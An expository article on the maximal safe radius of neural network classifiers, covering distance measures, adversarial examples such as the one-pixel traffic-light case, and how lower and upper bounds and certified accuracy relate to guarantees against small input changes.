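# The maximal safe radius of a neural network's decision: what it guarantees and what it does not

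## Classifiers, small input changes and how distance is measured

The maximal safe radius of an input to a neural network classifier is the distance from that input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Researchers care about this distance because a network that is very accurate on ordinary test data can still change its answer after an alteration that a person would barely notice. If someone proves that the distance is at least r, no alteration smaller than r can change the answer.

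### From an input to a decision

A classifier takes an input and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list. The input is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour photograph contributes three numbers (its red, green and blue levels), so an image of 112 by 112 pixels becomes a list of 37,632 numbers, which practitioners usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The network is a function f that takes n input numbers and computes m scores, one for each class. Its decision on an input x is the class i with the highest score fᵢ(x).

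The network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results with a constant offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. They then stay fixed, and in the standard case the same input always produces the same scores.

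Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, give a toy network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two scores:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0.5), the first hidden layer gives 1.5 and 0.5. The next gives 3 and 0, because the ReLU replaces −0.5 with 0. The scores are 3 and −6, and the decision is class 1. Many classifiers add a last step, the softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. People report these numbers as the network's "confidence". The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the decision.

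The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class, here 3 − (−6) = 9. As long as the margin for a class stays above zero, the decision stays with that class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. Class 2 never wins in the toy network, because y₁ is never negative and y₂ is never positive, so a classifier with no hidden layers illustrates the boundary better. Its scores are 2x₁ + x₂ for class A and x₁ + 3x₂ for class B. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the scores are 1.4 and 1.2, so the decision is A with a margin of 0.2. The margin of A over B is x₁ − 2x₂ at every input, so the boundary is the straight line x₁ = 2x₂. Adding 0.3 to the first number and 0.4 to the second gives (0.9, 0.6), where the scores are 2.4 and 2.7 and the decision changes to B.

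A margin is a difference in scores, not a distance between inputs. Multiplying every score by 100 would multiply the margin by 100 but leave the boundary where it was. We therefore can't tell from a large margin alone how far an input is from the boundary. We also need to know how fast the scores can change as the input moves.

### One pixel on a traffic light

Nexar, a dashboard-camera company, ran a public competition to recognise traffic lights, with more than eighteen thousand images labelled red, green or null (no light in view). The winning network was over 90% accurate. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) changed one pixel in an image of a red light that this network had classified correctly. The network then classified the image as green with 90% confidence, although the light still looks red to a person.

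An input like this is called an adversarial example. Someone slightly changes a correctly classified input so that the network gets it wrong, although the correct label stays the same. The red light was one of many such examples the search program found. Over 1,000 images, the program had to alter an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 numbers to change the decision, and it took about 0.3 seconds per image. When Wicker and colleagues tried only to change the decision to green, the dangerous outcome, they succeeded on all 500 images that the network had not already classified as green. The program had no access to the network's architecture or weights.

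Kwiatkowska, one of the three, later called the example with these images "somewhat artificial" in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2019), because in practice a car's controller would use additional sensors before deciding anything. Kwiatkowska and Zhang likewise call the one-pixel change potentially unsafe if there is no fallback safety measure. The experiment is good evidence that this classifier is unstable, but it doesn't estimate how often a car fitted with it would drive through a red light.

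In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any input, within a chosen distance of the original, on which the network's decision differs from its decision on the original. This definition does not mention the correct label, so it includes cases where a small change to an image corrects a wrong decision, which nobody would describe as a successful attack. "Class-changing input" is a clearer name for this broader notion.

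### How large is a change?

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. Most of the field uses the ℓp distances, three of which matter here. The symbols δ₁, δ₂, … denote how much each number in the input changes.

- The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change: max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …)

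For the change (0.3, 0.4), the ℓ1 distance is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4. For any change, the ℓ∞ distance is never larger than the ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ2 distance is never larger than the ℓ1 distance. The inputs within a given distance of a starting point form a "ball" around it. With two input numbers, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

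For an input of 37,632 numbers, such as a 112 by 112 colour image, the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. This is less apparent when the input has only two numbers. The table compares two changes to an image of this size. One turns a single black pixel white, and the other shifts every number by 8/255, about 3% of the available range.

| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
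| One pixel, all three channels from 0 to 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every number shifted by 8/255 | about 1,181 | about 6.1 | 0.031 |

The single-pixel change is the smaller of the two under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but about 32 times the larger under ℓ∞. This matters for the traffic light because Wicker and colleagues measured changes by counting the altered numbers (often written ℓ0) and let each one jump to the top or bottom of its range. The red-to-green change was tiny by that count but may have been close to the maximum possible under ℓ∞. A proof that the decision stays the same under every faint shift of the whole image, as measured by ℓ∞, would not have ruled it out.

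### Budgets and threat models

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance an attacker is assumed to be able to move an input. Under ℓ∞, every number in the input may change at once, but none by more than ε. For images, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as an example of the simple budgets used as the field developed. This budget is eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

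Any such number is based on the assumption, stated by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that changes within the budget do not alter the true class of the input. For example, the budget is supposed to be small enough that a picture of a red light still shows a red light after the change. No calculation on the network can check this, because it depends on what the picture shows.

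The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. In malware detection, for instance, the defender may worry only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls any level of knowledge between these "gray-box". Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

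Threat models in this field tend to assume, without saying so, that the attacker can set each pixel value directly rather than through a camera. They usually exclude, on purpose, attackers who flip bits in the stored weights or corrupt the data pipeline. According to Carlini and colleagues, if a defence's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack measured in ℓ∞ may show that the defence is of limited use, but it does not refute the claim.

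### Searching and proving

An attack is a search within the perturbation budget for an input that changes the network's predicted class. If the attack finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that no such input exists.

The two-class example from earlier shows why. The decision at (0.6, 0.2) is A, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows any input in a square around that point. The decision is still A at three of the square's corners, which are reached by raising both numbers by 0.1, lowering both, or raising x₁ and lowering x₂. A tester who tried only those three would miss the fourth corner, (0.5, 0.3), where the scores are 1.3 and 1.4 and the decision is B.

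Verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input in the ball. The margin is x₁ − 2x₂, so a change within a budget of 0.05 can lower it by at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15. Since the margin starts at 0.2, it stays at or above 0.05. The decision is therefore A everywhere in the square, including at points nobody tried, and no attacker can change it within this budget, however skilled or knowledgeable. The proof is this short because the classifier is simple. It can be infeasible for a deep network, whose scores can change slope at every ReLU, and much verification research concerns what to do in that case.

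Testing more inputs does not turn a failed search for class-changing inputs into a proof that none exist. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate attack searches far more efficiently than random testing, but it can also miss class-changing inputs. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the scores change fastest, and some defences block these attacks by disrupting the gradient without removing the class-changing inputs.

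Wu and colleagues ran a search and a proof side by side on an image of a handwritten 4. After a few iterations, the search had found a class-changing input at an ℓ2 distance of 2.84, while the proof guaranteed the decision only up to 0.012. The nearest class-changing input lies between those distances, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

Proofs became attractive largely because defences without them kept failing. A typical defence withstood the attacks known at the time, until somebody devised a better one. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) give two well-known examples of defences that failed against stronger attacks. One was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of another. The other was training on adversarial examples produced by a fast one-step attack. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues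 wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

Raghunathan and colleagues wanted a result that no later attack could overturn, so they trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%. The error on unaltered digits was 4.2%. The difference may reflect both real vulnerability and slack in the proof, and the 35% figure alone does not show how much comes from each.

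Most defences in use still lack such a proof. NIST describes many current mitigations as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. Rando and colleagues consider even the "toy" problem of robustness to small ℓp changes largely unsolved.

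## What the maximal safe radius is

A robustness proof covers a ball of some chosen radius around an input. The maximal safe radius is the upper limit on that radius, because any larger ball contains an input with a different decision.

### Two definitions of one distance

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the radius from inside the ball. They take the largest ε above zero for which the network gives every input within distance ε of x the same decision as x itself. Wu and colleagues had earlier defined it from outside, as the distance to the nearest class-changing input. Their formula also contains a target class c and a search limit d:

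MSR(k, d, α, c) = the minimum of ‖α − α′‖ₖ over all inputs α′ of class c within distance d of α

Here α is the starting input, k selects the distance (1, 2 or ∞), and c is any class other than the network's decision on α. If no input of class c lies within distance d of α, the result is d plus a small positive amount, which only means "more than d".

The target class matters when one wrong answer is worse than the others. For the red traffic light, the radius towards "green" may be larger than the radius towards "null", and the untargeted radius is the smaller of the two. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020), the lead author's doctoral thesis, drops the target and ties the limit d to human judgement. Once a change is so large that people can't recognise the image either, it makes little sense to require a network to give the original answer.

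The definitions also differ in which inputs they count. Wu and colleagues count only legal inputs, whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1, while Kwiatkowska and Zhang allow any real numbers. Excluding illegal inputs can remove class-changing inputs but cannot add any, so the radius over legal inputs is at least as large as the radius over all real inputs. A lower bound on the radius proved for all real inputs therefore also holds for legal ones.

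If both definitions use the same set of inputs and no target class, they give the same number as long as that number doesn't exceed d. Let r be the distance to the nearest class-changing input. A ball with radius less than r contains no class-changing input, so it is safe, while any ball with a larger radius than r contains at least one. So r is the upper limit on the radius of a safe ball.

What happens at exactly r needs more care. Take a small network with two inputs and one score:

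g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

This network keeps the first hidden layer of the toy network from the previous section and simplifies the rest. The decision is A if g is positive and B otherwise. This is equivalent to giving A a score of g and B a score of 0, so the margin is the absolute value of g.

At (1, 0) the score g is 1 and the decision is A. Moving right lowers g by 2 per unit, so g reaches 0 at (1.5, 0), where the decision is B. No input closer to (1, 0) changes the decision, so the radius is 0.5. Every ε below 0.5 is safe but 0.5 itself is not, so there is no largest safe ε.

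The point (2, 0) shows the opposite difficulty. Its decision is B, and so is the decision at (1.5, 0), half a unit away. Class A begins immediately to the left of (1.5, 0). A ball of radius exactly 0.5 is therefore safe, but there is no nearest class-changing input, because another is always slightly closer.

Mathematicians avoid both problems by replacing "largest" with the supremum, the smallest number that no safe ε exceeds, and "minimum" with the infimum, the largest number that no class-changing distance falls below. The supremum and infimum equal 0.5 at both points. The decision is guaranteed to be constant only at distances less than the radius, which is how Wu and colleagues word it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write that the decision is safe for perturbations "up to" the radius, which must mean perturbations smaller than the radius.

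Inputs beyond the radius can go either way. The point (−10, 0) lies 11 units from (1, 0), and its class is still A.

### Whose label counts

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the radius by the network's own decision on x. In the same survey, they define local robustness by the true label y, which every input in the ball must receive. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x correctly. If the correct class of (1, 0) is B, the radius is still 0.5, because the network gives the same wrong class to every input closer than that. Local robustness fails at every budget, including zero, because the ball always contains x itself.

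In some later definitions, the radius also depends on whether the classification is correct. *Towards Certifying ℓ_∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ_∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) uses a "robust radius" that equals the distance to the nearest class-changing input if the network classifies x correctly, and zero otherwise. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) takes the infimum of the budgets at which the ball contains any input whose class differs from the true label, so a misclassified input gets zero.

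Average radii depend on whether the radius is defined by the network's own decision or by the true label, because the true-label version gives misclassified inputs a radius of zero. If ten test inputs each have a radius of 0.5 by the network's own decision, and the network gets two of them wrong, the average is 0.5 by its own decision and 0.4 by the true label. The true-label version suits a labelled test set, where a wrong decision shouldn't raise the average just because it is stable. It can't be applied to a new input whose label is unknown, as is usually the case once a system is in use.

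### An older idea

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues defined this distance in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), before it was known as the maximal safe radius. They called it pointwise robustness and defined it as the infimum of the ℓ∞ radii within which the network's decision is not constant. They presented the definition as a formal version of an earlier problem, Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label.

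Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on any particular attack. Researchers often trained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm, then used the same algorithm to test whether the network had improved. On MNIST, a network fine-tuned on examples from Szegedy's algorithm looked more robust when tested with that algorithm, but Bastani and colleagues found no improvement when they used their own, more accurate search. The true distance to the nearest class-changing input depends only on the network, the input and the way of measuring distance, so a network cannot overfit to it in this way. Their search only approximates that distance, so their result is better evidence than the original test but does not prove that robustness had not improved.

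### The radius of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius has an exact formula. The score is f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and its sign decides the class. A change δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. To reach the boundary, the shift has to cancel the whole of f(x). How far the score can shift for a given amount of distance depends on the distance used:

- Under ℓ∞, every number can move by the full budget at once, so the radius is |f(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).
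- Under ℓ1, the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the number with the largest weight, so the radius is |f(x)| / max |wᵢ|.
- Under ℓ2, the shortest route runs straight along the weight vector, so the radius is |f(x)| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In each case the radius is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) contains a proof for every p from 1 to ∞.

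The linear classifier in the previous section had the margin x₁ − 2x₂, which is 0.2 at the input (0.6, 0.2). Its radius there is 0.2/2 = 0.1 under ℓ1, 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.089 under ℓ2, and 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius fits the earlier tests, where the decision stayed the same under a budget of 0.05 but could be changed under a budget of 0.1.

The three radii differ widely when there are many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier takes all 37,632 numbers of a small colour photograph as input, every weight is 1 or −1, and the score is 1. The radius is 1 under ℓ1, about 0.005 under ℓ2, and about 0.00003 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. It is so small because an attacker can change every number at once in the direction that lowers the score, and these tiny effects add up.

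With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each rival class. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (2015) treats the size of the smallest change that fools it as the distance to the nearest of these boundaries. The nearest boundary may not be the one for the second-highest class. Suppose the chosen class scores 5, a second class scores 4 and a third scores 2. If the margin over the second class can fall by 1 per unit of distance, that boundary is 1 unit away. If the margin over the third can fall by 6 per unit, its boundary is only 0.5 units away. Bastani and colleagues searched only towards the second-highest class to save time, which can overestimate the radius.

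### Exact radii for a small network

The network g is not linear, but it is simple enough to treat as a few linear pieces. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Setting a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ shows that the decision is B exactly when at least one of these holds:

- 2x₁ ≥ 3, or equivalently x₁ ≥ 1.5
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3

Class A is therefore the region to the left of three straight lines. The radius at a point inside it is the distance to the nearest line, and the linear formula gives each distance.

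| Input | Distance measure | To x₁ = 1.5 | To x₁ + x₂ = 3 | To x₁ − x₂ = 3 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ℓ1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | ℓ1 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 0.707 | 3.536 | 0.707 |
| (0, 2) | ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

From (1, 0), the shortest route to a class change alters x₁ alone, so all three distances give the same radius. From (0, 2), the nearest line is diagonal. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the nearest class-changing input is (0.5, 2.5), which raises both numbers by 0.5. Under ℓ1, that input is at distance 1, as are the inputs reached by raising either number alone by 1. The choice of distance can therefore change how two inputs rank. The decision at (0, 2) is more robust than the one at (1, 0) under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but equally robust under ℓ∞.

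### Confidence, fixed budgets and features

Both points have a margin of 1, which the softmax converts to a confidence of about 73%. Their ℓ1 radii differ by a factor of two because g falls by 2 per unit as x₁ grows from (1, 0), but by only 1 per unit near (0, 2) as either coordinate grows.

The margin gives a lower bound on the radius if the network is designed to limit how fast its scores can change. Zhang and colleagues built such a network. Instead of the usual weighted sum and ReLU, each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, then adds a constant. Changing the network's input by ε in ℓ∞ distance therefore changes each score by at most ε. The gap between the top score and any other score can shrink by at most 2ε, so the ℓ∞ radius at a correctly classified input is at least half the margin.

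Local robustness at a fixed budget is a yes-or-no property, and Wu presents the radius as a way to quantify it. Under ℓ2, the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) both pass at a budget of 0.4. At 0.6 only (0, 2) passes, and at 0.8 both fail. A pass at 0.4 doesn't show whether the radius is 0.41 or 40. Knowing the radius answers the yes-or-no question at every budget except one equal to the radius.

Feature robustness, which Wu and colleagues study alongside the radius, concerns attackers who can change only one part of an input. They divide an image into features such as sky, trees, cat and grass. In the simpler of their two versions, they find the smallest change within each feature that alters the class, then take the largest of these values. In their illustration, altering the class takes three changed pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass, so the feature robustness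 is 5. The maximal safe radius is only 2, because an attacker who can change pixels anywhere needs just two, in different features.

The running example behaves the same way if each input number counts as a feature. From (1, 0), changing the class requires moving x₁ alone by 0.5 or x₂ alone by 2. From (0, 2), it requires moving either number alone by 1, but moving both together requires an ℓ2 distance of only 0.707. Testing features one at a time can therefore miss the nearest class-changing input.

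### Many inputs, or most of one neighbourhood

Each input has its own radius, so Wu describes a network over a whole dataset by averaging the radii of its inputs, and calls this average the expected maximum safe radius. Wu notes that it is only an empirical indication and not a guarantee about the dataset. If nine inputs have a radius of 1 and a tenth has a radius of 0.01, the average is 0.901, but a change slightly larger than 0.01 can alter the network's decision on the tenth input.

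Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics that use a threshold ε. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a lower severity means a worse problem. For the two points in the running example, under ℓ2 with ε = 0.6, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 0.5. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important because a network with low frequency is robust most of the time, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that judgement. Frequency would also reveal the fragile tenth input in the previous example, which the average hides.

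Another quantity is the share of a neighbourhood on which the decision stays the same. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call computing such proportions quantitative verification. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6 around each of the two points is a square with sides of 1.2. Around (1, 0), the inputs of class B form a strip 0.1 wide along the right edge, or about 8.3% of the square. Around (0, 2), they form a small triangle in the upper right corner, about 1.4% of the square. Class B's share is six times as large in the first square, yet both points have the same ℓ∞ maximal safe radius of 0.5.

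In higher dimensions the unsafe share can be tiny even when the budget exceeds the radius. For a linear classifier with ten equally weighted input features and a budget 10% larger than its ℓ∞ radius, the class-changing inputs lie in one corner of the ball and make up about one ten-billionth of its volume. The share is a sensible measure if the changes are random noise spread evenly over the ball. The radius concerns the worst case, so a single bad direction is enough to limit it.

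### Safe regions that are not balls

Because the radius depends on the worst direction, it can describe the region around an input poorly. From (1, 0), a small step to the right changes the decision. That one boundary limits the ball to 0.5 in every direction, even though no step to the left changes the decision, however large.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, replace the ball with a box in which each input number has its own interval. They call a box maximal if widening any interval would let in a class-changing input. Around (1, 0), the ℓ∞ ball is a square with an area of 1. A box that keeps x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 can let x₂ range from −1.5 to 1.5, which triples the area. (All these limits exclude the endpoints.)

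The intervals need not be symmetric either. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, give an example with a single input between 0 and 1, where the class changes just above 0.5. Around the input 0.3, the symmetric safe region runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and the asymmetric one from 0 to 0.5. In the running example, the box around (1, 0) can extend to the left without limit.

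An input has only one largest ball for a given distance measure, but it can have many maximal boxes. If x₁ stops at 1.2 instead of 1.5, x₂ can range from −1.8 to 1.8, and neither box contains the other. Finding a largest box therefore requires choosing a measure of size. Li and colleagues maximise the box's volume, which is the product of its interval widths. The search is also harder than for a ball, because a box has two unknowns for every input number, whereas a ball has only its radius.

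Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used an optimiser to generate boxes and a precise verifier to check them. On a two-dimensional dataset, the average diameter of their boxes was 93% of the best possible, compared with at most 26% for earlier methods. On standard benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, their boxes had an average diameter 5.1 times that of the earlier methods' boxes, but took 19.9 times as long to compute. The earlier methods also produced boxes with unequal sides, so the factor of 5.1 does not compare boxes with balls.

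A larger box is useful when some numbers can change much more than others, but it doesn't increase the maximal safe radius. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.6 can still move the input from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0), where the decision is B, however far the box extends in other directions.

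## How a radius becomes a guarantee

A proven radius describes how a network behaves near one input. A guarantee about an attack also requires assumptions about the attacker and the software.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a system receives an input z, and let x be the input it would have received without the attack. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker starts from x.
2. The result, z, lies within ε of x.
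3. A sound method has proved that the maximal safe radius at x is greater than ε.
4. The function that the method analysed is the function that runs.

Every input with a different class from x is more than ε away from x. Since z is within ε of x, the analysed function gives z the same class as x, and therefore so does the running system. In our example, the network g has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 at (1, 0). An attacker who starts there with a budget of 0.3 can move each number by up to 0.3, and g's decision is A at every point the attacker can reach.

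None of the premises concerns the attacker's method or knowledge. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) therefore see certification as the way out of the cycle in which new attacks keep defeating new defenses.

Each premise can fail separately. A certificate at x covers only the ball around x, so it doesn't help if the attacker can submit an input outside that ball. For example, the point (1.4, 0) also belongs to class A, but its radius is only 0.1. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, so no analysis of the network can establish it.

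An ordinary programming mistake can make a certifier unsound. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found that an earlier certifier approved any input whose scores were all equal. Such an input is on the decision boundary, so its radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all 0, and the certifier will approve it at any budget. Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

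The last premise fails if the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the computer rounds its numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit the rounding errors to find inputs inside a certified radius that change the network's decision.

When all four premises hold, they guarantee only that the decision is unchanged. For the decision at z to be correct, the network must also have classified x correctly, and the true class must be the same at z as at x. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise argues that, in a safety case, evidence of robustness can't directly support a claim of reliability unless the robustness is measured against the true label.

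### Lower bounds certify, upper bounds refute

People rarely know the exact radius. They usually have a lower bound L from a proof, an upper bound U from an attack that found a class-changing input at that distance, or both. The true radius lies somewhere between L and U, which leaves three possibilities for a budget ε:

- If ε is below L, the decision is certified.
- If ε is at least U, the claim of robustness is false, and the input that the attack found is the counterexample.
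- If ε lies between L and U, the question is open.

For Wu and colleagues' handwritten 4, L = 0.012 and U = 2.84, so a budget of 0.01 is certified, a budget of 3 is refuted, and a budget of 1 is undecided. A better proof could raise L, and a better attack could lower U.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang list three outcomes of verification: the property holds, it fails and the verifier supplies a witness, or the result is inconclusive. People often treat the last two as the same. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) defines a verified safe radius, beyond which a verifier either confirms a class change or gives an "unclear answer". In the paper's example, two verifiers prove different radii around the same input. A point between the two radii counts as safe under the stronger verifier and unsafe under the weaker one, even though the network's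 decision there is the same. Treating an unproved input as unsafe may be sensible caution, but it isn't evidence that the network is fragile there.

Undecided cases are common. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers scale poorly to deep networks because their running time grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose too much precision to prove robustness.

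The argument applies most directly to a single input x that is known in advance, such as a reference image that an engineer has checked. The engineer can confirm that the network classifies x correctly and can take as long as necessary over the proof. The result covers only x and its neighbourhood.

### From one input to a test set

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a sound method certifies at budget ε. Mangal and colleagues call it verified robust accuracy. The table shows it for five inputs to the running example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3. The true classes are invented for illustration.

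| Input | True class | Decision | Radius | Correct? | Certified at 0.3? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | A | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | A | A | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1.3, 0) | A | A | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| (2.4, 0) | B | B | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 2) | B | A | 0.5 | no | yes | no |

The ordinary accuracy is 80% and the certified accuracy is 60%. Four of the five inputs have certificates, but the network misclassifies the input at (0, 2), so that input doesn't count toward certified accuracy.

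A weaker verifier would give a lower certified accuracy for the same network. If it could prove only half of each true radius, it would certify (1, 0) only up to a radius of 0.25, and the certified accuracy would fall to 40%.

Test inputs matter mainly as a sample of the inputs that the system will receive later. Theorem 5.3 in Mangal and colleagues relates certified accuracy to accuracy on those later inputs when an attacker perturbs them. Let D be the distribution of unperturbed inputs, F the network's decision and F\* the true class. The attacker replaces each input x with x + δ, where δ is no larger than ε. The attacker may choose a different δ for each input, and may do so at random. The theorem states that, whichever perturbations the attacker chooses, the accuracy of F on the perturbed inputs is at least its certified accuracy on D.

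To see why, take an input x that counts towards certified accuracy. The proof needs three steps:

- F(x) = F\*(x), because the network classifies x correctly.
- F(x + δ) = F(x), because x has a certificate at ε.
- F\*(x + δ) = F\*(x), because the theorem assumes that the true class does not change within ε of x.

Together these give F(x + δ) = F\*(x + δ), so the network also classifies the perturbed input correctly. Every input counted in certified accuracy therefore stays correct under attack. Some of the others may stay correct too, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

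In the five-input example, an attacker can move (1.3, 0) to (1.6, 0) and change its class to B, while (0, 2) remains misclassified. The other three decisions can't change. The worst possible accuracy under attack is therefore 60%, which equals the certified accuracy because the table uses exact radii.

The theorem concerns the whole distribution, but a test measures certified accuracy only on a finite sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to connect the two. If 60% of 10,000 independent draws count toward certified accuracy, the true certified accuracy is above 58.7% with 95% confidence. With only 100 draws, the same 60% gives a lower bound of about 47.7%. Neither bound applies if the system later receives inputs from a different distribution.

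Empirical robust accuracy, the more common alternative to certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and remain so under a fixed set of attacks. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, because an attack outside the set may succeed where those inside it failed. Accuracy under the worst attack therefore lies between the certified and the empirical figure. Raghunathan and colleagues proved a certified figure for MNIST by showing that error under the worst attack is at most 35%, so at least 65% of the test digits stay correctly classified.

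### How far apart are the true classes?

Theorem 5.3 has two assumptions about the true classes. The first, called ε-separability, is that any two natural inputs with different true classes are at least 2ε apart. The second is that every point within ε of a natural input has the same true class as that input.

The proof above uses only the second assumption, which is the stronger of the two. If two inputs with different true classes were less than 2ε apart, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need to have both classes. A stable true class therefore implies separation, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a badly written 4 may be far from every 9 in a dataset, yet a small change could make people read it as a 9.

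Separation is still worth measuring because the theorem doesn't apply to a dataset that lacks it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports measurements for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the smallest distance between images of different classes was 3 to 7 times the usual budget, and the theorem requires a factor of 2. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so the underlying distribution may contain closer pairs.

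Other datasets are not always separated. Of the thirteen in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), eight were fully separated, but five contained examples with very similar features and different labels, mostly where the data had been reduced to yes-or-no values. Separating those five would have required removing between 3% and 32% of their examples. The test was also lenient, because it counted data as separated even with an r as small as 0.00001, whereas the theorem needs separation in proportion to the attacker's budget.

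If two natural inputs are nearly identical but have different true classes, no classifier can be correct and robust on both. If the certified ball around one contains the other, the network gives both the same class and must be wrong about at least one. Mangal and colleagues accept this, but consider it reasonable to assume that natural inputs from different classes are separated wherever people would want robustness.

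### Checking a live input

A system in use receives only z, which may be a clean input or one that an attacker has already altered, so the original x is unknown. A proof about test images does not cover z unless z is close to one of them.

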